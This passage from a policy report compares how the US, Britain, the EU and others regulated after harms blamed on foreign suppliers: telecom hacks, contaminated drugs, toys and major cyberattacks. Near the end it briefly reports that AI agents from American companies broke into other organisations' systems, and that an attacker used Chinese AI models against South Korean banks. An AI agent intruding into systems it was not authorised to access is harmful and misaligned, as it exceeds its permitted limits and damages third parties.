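Between 2019 and 2022, the FCC denied or revoked the licences of three state-owned Chinese carriers, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. After Salt Typhoon, the House Select Committee on the CCP subpoenaed all three and interviewed eight of their staff under oath. The committee reports in *Stranger Pings* (2026) that the carriers never fully left the US. The FCC had stopped them from selling certain services, but it could not make them remove their equipment, give up space in data centres or cut their connections to other networks.

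China Telecom's American subsidiary still had ten active sites in seven metropolitan areas, and Huawei had made about a quarter of the subsidiary's U.S. transmission hardware, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup*. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*, noted that the House committee counted 143 active China Mobile network assets in American facilities.

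The committee's evidence linking China Mobile to Salt Typhoon is weaker. In data from the days when the attack became public, a China Mobile network appeared at least 192 times in the routes internet traffic took to the hackers' servers. Large carriers pass along traffic for many customers, and the committee accepted that the routing data was not definitive. It did not allege that China Mobile's American staff knew about the campaign. Beijing disputes the report.

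The findings can support either kind of policy. Someone who wants more restrictions will conclude that the earlier ones were too narrow, as the committee mostly did. It recommended new powers over equipment that foreign adversaries keep in the country, and money to replace that equipment. It also recommended funding to make internet routing more secure for everyone, but not restoring a security duty on American carriers. The committee exists to investigate China and was likely to concentrate on it, so its choices are weak evidence of what Congress as a whole would prefer.

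### Britain and the European Union did both

Worry about a foreign supplier can help to produce security rules for the whole industry, as it did in Britain. The controversy over Huawei's role in 5G networks led the government to review the whole telecom supply chain. In 2019 the review concluded that carriers had too little commercial reason to invest in security, whoever made their equipment. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave ministers the power to restrict particular suppliers and required all public telecom providers to identify and reduce security risks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaching these duties.

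In 2022 the government used the first power to order 35 operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Detailed security regulations for every provider took effect the same month. Neuberger said in December 2024 that British officials had told her their rules would have helped to find and contain Salt Typhoon sooner. This is not strong evidence that the rules work, because the officials were judging their own policy, but the rules do cover the kinds of weakness the hackers used.

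A Conservative government passed the British law, so parties of the right don't always prefer bans to general duties. The legal basis for the duties may matter more than which party is in power. Parliament wrote new duties into a statute, which only Parliament can repeal. The FCC tried to base similar duties on a 1994 wiretap law, and the votes of two commissioners were enough to undo them.

The European Union began by giving telecom operators general security duties and has found it harder to ban suppliers. EU law already required operators to manage security risks when member states agreed on a set of 5G measures in 2020, including limits on high-risk suppliers. Those limits were voluntary, and by mid-2023 only ten of the 27 countries had used them against particular suppliers. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making them compulsory, which would give operators about three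 years to remove key components made by high-risk suppliers from their mobile networks. The same package would simplify some paperwork under the EU's general cybersecurity law but keep operators' basic security duties.

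## What laws followed contaminated drugs and toys from abroad?

Congress has also passed general safety rules after blaming a foreign supplier. In 2007 and 2008, Americans learned that some popular toys had lead in their paint and that a common blood thinner was contaminated. Both problems began in Chinese factories or workshops, and both led to laws that also applied to American manufacturers. Congress took about a year to pass the toy law and more than four years to pass the drug law.

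### Contaminated heparin

Heparin, a drug made from pig intestines, is used to prevent blood clots during dialysis and heart surgery. More than half of the world's supply is made with raw material from China. In January 2008 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned that dialysis patients were having severe allergic reactions to heparin sold by Baxter, an American company. The agency traced the active ingredient to a plant in China.

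In March, scientists identified the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a cheap arthritis supplement. It is so similar to heparin that the standard tests had missed it. FDA investigators believed that Chinese producers of crude heparin had added it to cut costs, according to GAO's *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010). (The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

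Counts of the deaths varied enormously.

| Count | Deaths | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, early 2008 | 4 | Patients who died after the first reactions came to light |
| FDA, April 2008 | 62, revised from 19 | Deaths since January 2007 with allergic symptoms or low blood pressure |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, by April 2008 | 81 | Deaths linked to Baxter's multidose vials |
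| FDA, June 2008 | 149 | The same symptoms as in April, among 246 reported deaths of heparin patients |
| FDA's case-by-case analysis | 3 | Deaths with a "probable or likely" link to heparin, out of 94 |

Barnes (2008), in *Heparin death tally worsens; FDA issues device warning*, attributed the rise in the death tally from 19 to 62 to late reports and a wider search of existing reports. The figure of 81 comes from NEJM Clinician.

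Many heparin patients are already very ill, so some would have died anyway. Still, FDA's *Information on Adverse Event Reports and Heparin* lists 95 deaths with the suspicious symptoms between November 2007 and February 2008, compared with three in all of 2006. Publicity probably explains part of the increase, because doctors report more deaths once they know what to look for. The figure of three, however, is too strict, because only 13 of the 94 reports gave the heparin's lot number, so FDA usually couldn't tell whether a patient had received a contaminated batch.

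FDA did not ban Chinese heparin. From March it tested imports at the border unless the American buyer had promised to test them, and by June 2010 it had found the contaminant in three of 141 samples. It also put seven businesses on a list of drug makers whose shipments it could detain without examination. It chose them for breaking manufacturing standards that apply everywhere, so this was closer to enforcing existing law than to restricting imports by country of origin.

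A ban would also have been dangerous because Baxter and its main competitor, APP, each supplied about half of the American market, and both got most of their crude heparin from China. The FDA had Baxter delay its wider recall for three weeks, until APP could make enough heparin to replace Baxter's.

The standard for heparin itself changed quickly. In June 2008 the United States Pharmacopeia, a private body whose drug standards have legal force, added tests for the contaminant. The tests applied to all heparin sold in the United States, whoever made it.

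### Why nobody had inspected the plant

FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that made the ingredient for Baxter's heparin. Medical News Today reported that FDA had meant to inspect it but confused its name with that of another company it had already checked. GAO found that FDA inspected no Chinese heparin firms in the 20 months before the crisis.

The law required FDA to inspect American drug plants every two years but set no schedule for foreign ones. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2008) estimated that FDA inspected about 8% of foreign plants a year. At that rate, inspecting them all would take more than 13 years. FDA inspected domestic plants about every 2.7 years.

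FDA inspectors could do little when a foreign company refused to cooperate. During the crisis, two Chinese firms that collected crude heparin from small workshops denied them full access. FDA recorded both visits as needing no further action, and officials said a refusal was usually not enough to justify stopping a company's shipments. The Chinese government denied that the contamination had happened in China and declined to let FDA conduct a criminal investigation there. Four years later, nobody had identified or punished the culprits, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012).

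### From the first bill to the 2012 drug law

Representative John Dingell, a Democrat who chaired the House committee overseeing FDA, had a draft bill ready by April 2008. His committee had held a hearing on weak foreign inspections in November 2007, before anyone knew about the contaminated heparin. The contamination helped win support from both industry and politicians (PharmTech, 2008), as a focusing event is expected to do.

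The draft became a bill in 2009 but did not pass. The bill would have put foreign and domestic plants on the same inspection schedule, funded by fees from both. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Globalization Act of 2009* (2009), it would also have required all manufacturers to check their suppliers and allowed FDA to order recalls. Faegre Drinker (2010), a law firm, described a Senate bill from August 2010 and a new House bill that December as its successors. Dingell and his allies tried again in April 2011.

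The drug safety measures finally became law as part of a bill that Congress could not easily reject. FDA depends on fees from drug companies, and Congress has to renew the agency's power to collect them every five years. Thaul, Bagalman and colleagues (2012) noted in *The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act (P.L. 112-144)* that committee leaders called the 2012 renewal "must-pass legislation". President Obama signed it on 9 July 2012. Much of the delay arose because Congress had passed the previous renewal only a few months before the heparin crisis.

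The law's section on drug supply chains combined rules for imports with rules for everyone, as FDA set out in its overview.

| Imports and foreign plants | All manufacturers |
|---|---|
| Importers have to register and follow good importer practices | Plants have to register every year and give a unique identifier |
| FDA can demand evidence that a shipment complies before letting it in | FDA schedules inspections by risk, wherever the plant is |
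| FDA can destroy rejected shipments worth $2,500 or less | A drug is legally adulterated if its maker delays, limits or refuses an inspection |
| American law covers violations abroad if the drug was meant for the United States | Makers have to manage the risks of their raw materials |
| FDA can rely on inspections by capable foreign regulators | Anyone who knowingly adulterates a drug in a way likely to cause serious harm faces up to 20 years in prison |

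The rule on refusing inspections addressed what had happened at the two Chinese firms, but it applies equally to American plants. The rule on scheduling inspections made the treatment of foreign and American plants more equal, partly by reducing what FDA had to do at home, since it replaced the two-year schedule for American plants. Congress left out the power to order recalls and a system for tracking drugs through the supply chain. Thaul and colleagues reported that members could not agree on the tracking system.

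American drug makers had a commercial reason to want equal treatment. PharmTech complained that domestic companies could expect an inspection every two or three years while most foreign competitors had never had one, which encouraged companies to move jobs abroad. Stigler's argument that industries want regulation fits this case well, because a general rule was likely to raise foreign competitors' costs more than domestic ones.

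The heparin case also conflicts with a prediction based on Stone's causal stories. FDA thought the contamination was deliberate, which should have favoured exclusion over better standards. The perceived motive may matter. Diluting a drug for profit looks like a crime that better tests can catch, but people who suspect a foreign government of sabotage may have less faith in tests.

### Two disasters with American makers

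In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison related to antifreeze. The company did not test the product's safety before selling it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

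A bill to strengthen drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement that companies show the FDA a new drug was safe before selling it, and President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938.

The second disaster came two months after Obama signed the 2012 drug law. The New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, had shipped clinics around the country thousands of vials of a steroid contaminated with mould. More than 750 patients became ill, many with fungal meningitis, and at least 64 died. Compounding pharmacies mix drugs for individual patients and mostly answer to state regulators, but this one operated more like a factory.

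Congress responded in November 2013 with a new legal category for large compounders, called outsourcing facilities. Compounders that join must follow federal manufacturing standards and accept FDA inspections, but joining is voluntary. The same law created the national tracking system that Congress had left out in 2012.

| Disaster | Blamed company | Time until the law | Whom the main safety rule bound |
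|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | American | About 8 months | Every maker of a new drug |
| Heparin | Chinese suppliers of an American brand | About 4½ years | Every drug maker, with extra duties on importers |
| Contaminated steroid | American | About 14 months | Compounders that chose to register |

The heparin law took much longer to pass than the other two. The timing of the fee renewal explains this more simply than the idea that foreign blame weakens pressure for general rules, and new heparin tests had removed the immediate danger within months. The law's scope also suggests that foreign blame did not weaken that pressure. Congress imposed rules on more companies after the Chinese contamination than after the Massachusetts one, when it had to overcome resistance from American pharmacists.

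### Lead paint and the 2008 toy law

In August 2007 the American toy company Mattel recalled about 967,000 Chinese-made toys because their paint contained too much lead, which can damage children's brains. On 14 August it announced a much larger recall of Chinese-made toys, mostly for another reason, that included 253,000 more with lead paint.

Many Americans wanted to act against China. In one poll, 63% said they would probably join a boycott of Chinese goods until the Chinese government improved its regulation. Congress instead passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, by 424 votes to 1 in the House and 89 to 3 in the Senate. President Bush signed it on 14 August 2008, exactly a year after Mattel's larger recall.

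The law set limits for lead in any product for children aged 12 or under, wherever it was made. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*, the limit was 600 parts per million at first, 300 after a year and 100 after three years if manufacturers could technically achieve it. The limit for lead in paint fell from 600 parts per million to 90. The law also restricted phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, and made an existing voluntary toy standard compulsory.

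Manufacturers had to have children's products tested by an accredited independent laboratory and label them so that buyers could identify a recalled batch. The law already counted importers as manufacturers, so if the Consumer Product Safety Commission could not reach a factory in China, it could make the American importer carry out and pay for the recall.

Small American producers protested that they were paying for the mistakes of large importers. A workshop that makes a few dozen wooden trains has to spread the cost of laboratory testing over a few dozen sales, while Mattel can spread it over millions. Large companies could also apply to use their own laboratories if these were protected from pressure within the company, and the commission approved several of Mattel's in 2009.

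The commission postponed many of the testing requirements, and Congress amended the law in 2011 to allow cheaper testing or exemptions for producers with small sales and small batches, although they still needed independent tests for some hazards, including lead paint. The amendment also relaxed the lead limits for most second-hand goods. The law therefore bound domestic companies, and enough of them were affected to get it changed.

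### Design flaws and Mattel's apology

Design flaws, not lead paint, caused most of the year's recalls. *Toy Recalls* (Bapuji and Beamish, 2007) examined 40 toy recalls in the United States from January to mid-August 2007, of which 26 were for design flaws and 10 for manufacturing flaws. Chinese factories had made the toys in 38 of the 40 recalls, but Western toy companies usually do the designing, so they were responsible for most of the problems.

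Most of the toys Mattel recalled on 14 August had a design flaw that made them dangerous even if the factory followed Mattel's plans perfectly. Small, powerful magnets could come loose from the toys, and a child who swallowed two could suffer a perforated intestine.

The figures are imperfect because the researchers classified the flaws from recall notices, whose wording companies negotiate with the commission. But four people coded the notices independently and agreed closely, and the pattern was similar over a longer period. Of 550 recalls since 1988, design flaws accounted for 76% and manufacturing flaws for about 10%, according to Beamish and Bapuji (2008), in *Toy Recalls and China*. China's share of recalls is also less striking given that it accounted for 88% of toy imports in 2007.

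Mattel's chief executive, Robert Eckert, had blamed suppliers for not following the rules, which was true of the lead paint but misleading about the magnets. Weaver's account of blame avoidance would predict this response, since Mattel had the most to lose if parents blamed its designs. On 21 September, however, Mattel apologised to the Chinese government for harming the reputation of Chinese manufacturers over the magnets. The company depended on those manufacturers, so it had reasons beyond fairness to apologise.

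The new law covered flaws in both design and manufacturing. Its compulsory toy standard included requirements for magnets. A ban on Chinese toys would still have let Mattel make the same magnetic toys in Mexico.

### Cough syrup and foreign inspections since 2022

Diethylene glycol, the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide, has killed children again in recent years. By January 2023 the World Health Organization had counted more than 300 people, mostly children under five, killed by contaminated medicines in Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan. Some of the products also contained ethylene glycol, a similar poison. Manufacturers may use these chemicals in place of safer, more expensive ingredients, or buy ingredients that already contain them.

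Gambia traced the deaths to syrups from an Indian company, Maiden Pharmaceuticals, which denied responsibility. From July 2023 Gambia required tests on all medicines from India before shipment, including those from companies with no connection to the deaths. In Indonesia, where the manufacturers were domestic, the government temporarily stopped sales of all syrup medicines, and a court later jailed executives of one of the companies. Uzbekistan jailed 23 people, including some involved in importing the medicines, over syrups from another Indian company.

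The interest-group explanation fits Gambia's response poorly, because the country has almost no drug industry that would gain from restricting Indian products. Gambia may have singled out Indian products because it couldn't test everything and the poisoned syrup had come from India.

In June 2023, under pressure from foreign customers, India began requiring government laboratories to test cough syrup before companies could export it. The rule did not cover syrup sold in India, which left Indian children with less protection than foreign ones. In 2025, more than 20 Indian children died after taking a domestic cough syrup that contained diethylene glycol.

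In the United States, the 2012 law still shapes how FDA deals with foreign plants. *Drug Safety* (Crosse, 2011) reports that FDA inspected 424 foreign plants and 1,015 domestic ones in fiscal year 2009. By 2015 it was inspecting more foreign plants than domestic ones, though the pandemic later interrupted this work. An FDA official said the agency had made more surprise visits to Indian and Chinese plants in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

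FDA has also warned two Chinese ingredient makers for refusing to hand over records (RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*). The 2012 law had strengthened the agency's power to demand them. The agency still holds American manufacturers to the same standards, and has recently sent warnings to American companies as well as Chinese and Indian ones.

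Policy may now be moving away from equal treatment. In July 2026 the FDA proposed rules to identify hidden foreign factories that supply raw drug materials, reduce paperwork for American manufacturers and reduce dependence on foreign drugs (Hagstrom and Mizell (2026), in *FDA moves to expose hidden foreign drug factories, strengthen domestic production*). Finding hidden factories would help enforce the general standards. Favouring domestic production is a different aim, and American plants can also make contaminated drugs.

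### Why general rules were possible

It probably helped that in both cases Congress only had to give existing agencies new powers and duties. But the toy agency had so few commissioners that it lost the power to make rules in February 2008. The telecom case also shows that having a working agency is not enough, since the FCC was operating normally when it dropped its security requirement for carriers.

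It also helped that a laboratory can measure lead in any toy, whoever made it. The heparin case is some evidence that this matters. The test for the contaminant became a general standard within months, while rules on inspections and suppliers, which are harder to express as a number, took years. A good test makes a general rule easier to write and enforce, but lawmakers or regulators still have to want the rule. Laboratories can also detect mould in a steroid, yet Congress made its main rule for compounders voluntary.

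Domestic importers shared the blame, and Americans knew Mattel and Baxter much better than their foreign suppliers. The toy industry's main trade association called for mandatory testing in September 2007, probably because its members needed parents to trust toys again before Christmas. American carriers also shared the blame after the Salt Typhoon hacks, but they lobbied against the new rule. Shared blame seems to lead to general rules mainly when companies expect a rule to win back customers or burden their competitors.

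Governments singled out China when they wanted to, even though trade law's national treatment rule gave Congress a reason not to. In June 2007 the FDA began detaining several kinds of Chinese farmed seafood unless the importer could show that a shipment was free of banned drugs. Congress blocked imports of Chinese poultry through spending bills, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled against the United States in 2010. India banned Chinese toys in January 2009, then within weeks allowed those that met international safety standards. Trade law may have shortened India's ban.

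How easily a country can replace the foreign product explains these choices better. American shops could buy shrimp and chicken elsewhere, but they could not quickly replace most of their toys, and hospitals could not do without Chinese heparin. When a ban would cause shortages, a government has to make the foreign product safer, and it can then apply the same standard to domestic companies at little extra cost.

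The toy law is weaker evidence against displacement than its votes suggest. More than 90% of toys sold in the United States were imports, so a rule covering all toys mostly affected foreign factories and the companies that used them. The drug law is a harder test because the United States had a large drug industry, but that industry wanted its foreign competitors to face the same inspections. AI differs from both cases because American customers can fairly easily replace a Chinese model with an American one, and a general safety rule would fall heavily on American developers, who have less to gain from it than American drug makers did.

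## When a foreign state is behind a cyberattack, is the hacked company still held to account?

When a foreign state breaks into an American company, the government can punish the attacker, or it can make the company or its software supplier fix the weakness. Officials could test heparin and toys for hazards, but a cyberattack involves no shipment to inspect, and the attacker usually has no product on sale to ban.

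Punishing the attacker mostly means criminal charges, sanctions and expelling diplomats. American courts can rarely reach the suspects, so the main hope is to deter the next attack. Fixing the weakness helps against every attacker, including ones nobody has identified. It also fits Guido Calabresi's argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A credit bureau can update its software for far less than it would cost to change what Chinese intelligence does.

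Hacked companies argue that no private business can be expected to keep out a foreign intelligence service, and that a fine punishes the victim of a crime. These objections are sometimes fair, so American regulators often ask whether a company took reasonable precautions rather than whether the attacker got in.

### Equifax settled before prosecutors named China

Equifax learned in March 2017 that some of its software needed an urgent security update. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its security team ordered staff to install the update within 48 hours, but the company never checked that they had. In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, the federal consumer finance regulator and 50 states and territories. The settlement also required outside assessments of its security every two years.

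Prosecutors charged the four Chinese officers seven months later. The charges did not undo the settlement, but this is weak evidence about the effect of foreign blame because the regulators had already finished. The FTC's later rulemaking is more informative. The agency proposed stricter data security rules for financial companies, including credit bureaus, in 2019 and adopted them in October 2021, well over a year after the government publicly blamed China for the Equifax theft.

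Blaming a state could still protect a hacked organisation from lawsuits by people whose data was stolen. They generally have to show a real risk of harm before a federal court will hear their case. As Eichensehr notes, judges have assumed that hackers are criminals who intend to commit fraud, but a state's spies may have no interest in fraud.

A security firm attributed the 2015 theft of federal employees' records from the Office of Personnel Management to China. In 2019 an appeals court ruled that the employees could sue because they faced enough risk of identity theft, even though the motive may have been espionage. Judge Stephen Williams disagreed because he thought foreign spies were more likely to be responsible. If more judges took his view, an organisation could escape some lawsuits by showing that a foreign government had stolen the data.

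### SolarWinds brought sanctions and a software order

Russian intelligence used network management software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company, to get into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. On 15 April 2021 President Biden announced sanctions on Russia and expelled ten diplomats, partly over this attack. On 12 May he signed an executive order on cybersecurity, which began a process of requiring the government's software suppliers to follow secure development practices.

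The administration evidently did not think that accusing Russia was enough. The order applied to suppliers of any nationality. The president could not set a security standard for all commercial software on his own, so the order used the government's purchasing power, and officials hoped suppliers would sell the safer product to everyone.

In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew part of this policy, the government-wide requirement that suppliers sign a form confirming they followed the practices. It let each agency decide what to ask suppliers for instead.

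The attempt to hold SolarWinds itself to account also failed. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging they had misled investors about its security. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the claims about what SolarWinds said after discovering the attack. He let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over an earlier security statement on the company's website, but the agency dropped the suit in November 2025, saying only that it was using its discretion.

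Two Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had argued in a related case that the SEC should treat hacked companies as victims of crime rather than perpetrators. That argument would also protect a company hacked by Americans, so even if the argument helped end the suit, Russia's involvement may not have mattered much. In 2023, the SEC adopted a general rule that gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide it is important to investors.

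### Colonial Pipeline led to binding orders

In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut its pipeline for several days, and many petrol stations ran dry. Biden said that there was no evidence the Russian government was involved, but that Russia bore some responsibility because the criminals were in Russia.

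The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which also oversees pipeline security, had until then relied on voluntary guidelines. Within three weeks it ordered operators of the most important pipelines to report cyber incidents, appoint a security coordinator and look for gaps in their defences. A second order in July required specific protective measures. Operators complained that it was too rigid, and in 2022 the TSA gave them more freedom in how to meet its goals. It has kept renewing the orders, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule.

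The TSA used its emergency power to issue security orders without first asking for public comment. Securitization theory predicts this kind of shortcut after an attack on essential infrastructure. But the orders bound American pipeline companies, even though the known culprits were foreign. Treating an incident as a security emergency can therefore speed up domestic rules too, at least when an agency has emergency powers over the industry.

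### A reporting law without a final rule

The SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks also helped produce a law that covers many more companies. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes the law as a move from voluntary to mandatory reporting. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has to write the detailed rule.

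Companies covered by the rule would have 72 hours to report a serious incident after reasonably concluding that it had happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties would apply whether the attacker was a foreign state, a criminal or a disgruntled employee. The law does not require companies to improve their security. It also stops regulators from punishing a company on the basis of information they have only because the company reported it. This should make companies more willing to report, but it limits how far regulators can use the reports to hold them to account.

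CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024, estimating that it would cover more than 316,000 organisations. Many of them asked for a narrower rule that fitted better with other federal reporting requirements. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and then a September 2026 target, but by then the White House's cyber director was promising that the final rule would fit with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

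The CIRCIA reporting rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until it takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA, so companies still have no duty to report under the law more than four years after Congress passed it. Companies' objections to its cost and scope explain more of the delay than the involvement of foreign attackers does.

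### Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board

In May and June 2023, a group linked to China stole email from Microsoft's cloud service. According to IT Brew (2024), it got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and the department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft.

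The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated. The Department of Homeland Security had set it up in February 2022, as called for in Biden's order after SolarWinds. The board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, but it was much weaker. It was an advisory committee of government officials and private experts, managed and funded by CISA. It could not force anyone to testify or hand over documents, impose fines, or make rules.

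The board's report, released in April 2024, blamed the Chinese group for the theft and Microsoft for making it possible. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes the report's main conclusion that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and found that some other cloud providers had precautions that Microsoft lacked. This comparison is a good answer to the claim that nobody could have stopped a state, because if competitors facing the same attackers had better defences, Microsoft could have had them too.

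An independent inquiry also makes it harder for a company to control the public account of an attack. Microsoft had published a theory about how the hackers succeeded, and left it uncorrected for months after realising it had no evidence for it. It corrected the theory in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Prosecutors and intelligence agencies would have had less reason to press this point, since they mainly wanted to know who the hackers were.

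The board had no power to punish Microsoft, but publicity had some effect. Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, and its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. The board also recommended changes for all cloud providers, as CIO Dive reported, but no agency made them a general rule. Microsoft paid no fine and remained a major government supplier.

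The board also never produced a report on SolarWinds, although Biden's order had told it to start there. Its first review was of a flaw in a widely used piece of free software. A government that controls an inquiry can leave out a case that might embarrass it or its suppliers.

### What ended with the board

On 20 January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating the Salt Typhoon hacks of telecom carriers. TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move* quotes his aim of ending "the misuse of resources". Because Huffman dismissed every committee, the decision is poor evidence that he wanted to protect the carriers, but it did spare them an independent account of their failings.

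One member told Axios that the review was in its early stages (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). The board had taken a few years to learn how to run an investigation, and a former member, Katie Moussouris, expected any successors to have to start again. They would have inherited the interview notes but not the interviewers' experience.

The loss of the review mattered most when the FCC reconsidered its security ruling for carriers later that year. A finished review could have tested the carriers' claims that they had improved and examined who had ignored earlier warnings. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government heard four years ago that weaknesses in the country's telecom networks had created a "perilous" situation.

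No equivalent board has replaced the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). MeriTalk reported that Troy Edgar, then the nominee for deputy homeland security secretary, told senators the board would return "at the right time". Four Democratic senators asked the department in May 2025 to bring it back. In November 2026, after a run of outages at Microsoft, the aviation regulator, the National Security Agency and JPMorgan Chase, Rosenzweig complained in *Quo iisti CSRB?* (2026) that the public had only the organisations' own explanations. The House committee on China investigated Salt Typhoon, but its report concentrated on Chinese carriers.

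Members of Congress have proposed replacements. In September 2026 Senator Markey introduced a bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, after AI agents from American companies broke into other organisations' systems. CyberScoop's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026) reports that the president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and examine near misses, but not assign legal fault. Two months later, members of both parties backed another proposal, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series of tech outages* (2026).

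Markey's bill would fix the old board's most obvious weaknesses. A department could not abolish a board created by statute with a memo, and the new board could use subpoenas to compel answers from unwilling companies. The bill's ban on assigning legal fault would also help the board gather evidence, because witnesses are more candid when what they say won't lead straight to a penalty. The old board had no power to assign legal fault either, but it still harshly criticized Microsoft in its report on the company.

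### Why companies like to name a state

Research on corporate reputation helps to explain why a hacked company might want to emphasise a foreign attacker. One theory divides crises into those where the company is a victim, those that are accidental and those it could have prevented. The more people hold the company responsible, the more its reputation suffers. A company that names a foreign government is asking people to see it as a victim.

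Blaming a foreign state may not be the best way for a hacked company to repair its reputation. Kuipers and Schonheit (2021), in *Data breaches and effective crisis communication*, compared eight hacked companies, including Equifax. Those that admitted responsibility tended to recover better, and denial did lasting damage. Eight cases are too few to rule out other explanations. For example, companies with less to hide may find it easier to apologise. But the result resembles what Miller and Reeves found for political leaders.

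Lawyers have other reasons to be cautious about blaming a state. Mike Egan of the law firm Cooley told a 2026 security conference that some of his clients had a "misconception" about the benefits, Channel Dive reported. He said customers who thought they were dealing with an ordinary data breach start to wonder what North Korea will do with their records, and the story stays in the news longer. A listed company may also have to issue a correction if its accusation turns out to be wrong. Brett Callow, who advises hacked companies, warned that the accused may retaliate through diplomacy or by leaking the stolen data.

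Insurance gives companies another reason to keep quiet. Egan was examining whether several clients' policies excluded acts of war, an issue that also arose after NotPetya. The drug company Merck won its NotPetya case in a New Jersey appeals court in 2023, because the judges thought the war exclusion in its policy was meant for traditional warfare. Insurers had already begun to rewrite their policies. From March 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London required cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks, so a company with one of these policies might prefer its attacker to be an ordinary criminal.

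Companies take a risk by not naming the attacker, too. In 2024 the SEC fined the communications company Avaya $1 million over its disclosures about the SolarWinds attack, partly because it had not told investors that a state was probably responsible. Callow also thought that if a company refused to comment, someone else would comment instead. Companies therefore have strong but conflicting incentives when deciding whether to name an attacker, so governments have good reason to check their claims.

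### When accusations and domestic duties went together

| Attack | Action against the attackers | Action against the hacked company | Wider duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2017 | Charges against four Chinese officers | Settlement of at least $575 million | Stricter FTC security rules for financial companies |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Sanctions on Russia | SEC suit, later dropped | Security requirements for federal software suppliers, later relaxed |
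| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Seizure of part of the ransom | Proposed fine of almost $1 million | Binding orders for major pipelines |
| Microsoft email, 2023 | No announced charges or sanctions | Critical report, but no fine | Recommendations only |

In these cases, blaming foreigners did not stop officials from examining the American companies. One reason is that prosecutors and diplomats pursued the attackers while regulators dealt with the companies, so neither group had to choose between them.

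The scrutiny led to binding duties largely where the government already had the power to impose them. The FTC already regulated how credit bureaus protect data, the TSA could give orders to pipeline operators, and the White House could set terms for federal suppliers. No federal agency had similar authority over the security of cloud services in general, so the Microsoft inquiry ended in recommendations. Public disruption probably helped as well, since drivers noticed the fuel shortage immediately but few people outside the government noticed the email theft.

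Party politics may explain part of the pattern. The Biden administration introduced all the wider duties in the table, and the Trump administration has since relaxed one of them. But the Equifax settlement dates from Trump's first term, and the pipeline orders outlasted Biden's presidency, so the pattern does not follow party lines completely.

These cases suggest that naming a foreign culprit is not enough for a domestic company to escape accountability. They are a weaker test of displacement because banning a foreign product would not have addressed any of the four attacks. After Salt Typhoon, by contrast, officials could restrict Chinese equipment, and the FCC cited those restrictions when it dropped its security ruling for carriers. An attack that uses a Chinese AI model would also give officials a product to ban, even if the attacker had no connection to the model's developer.

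## How have governments responded to harms traced to Chinese AI models?

In autumn 2026 an attacker used Chinese AI models, among other tools, to break into South Korean banks. The South Korean authorities concentrated on the banks' defences and announced no ban on the models. Two months before the attacks, the United States had signed an order excluding one of the developers, DeepSeek, from its civilian agencies. Governments have often restricted Chinese AI without an incident, while the worst incident so far led mainly to demands on the victims.

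### DeepSeek's first weeks

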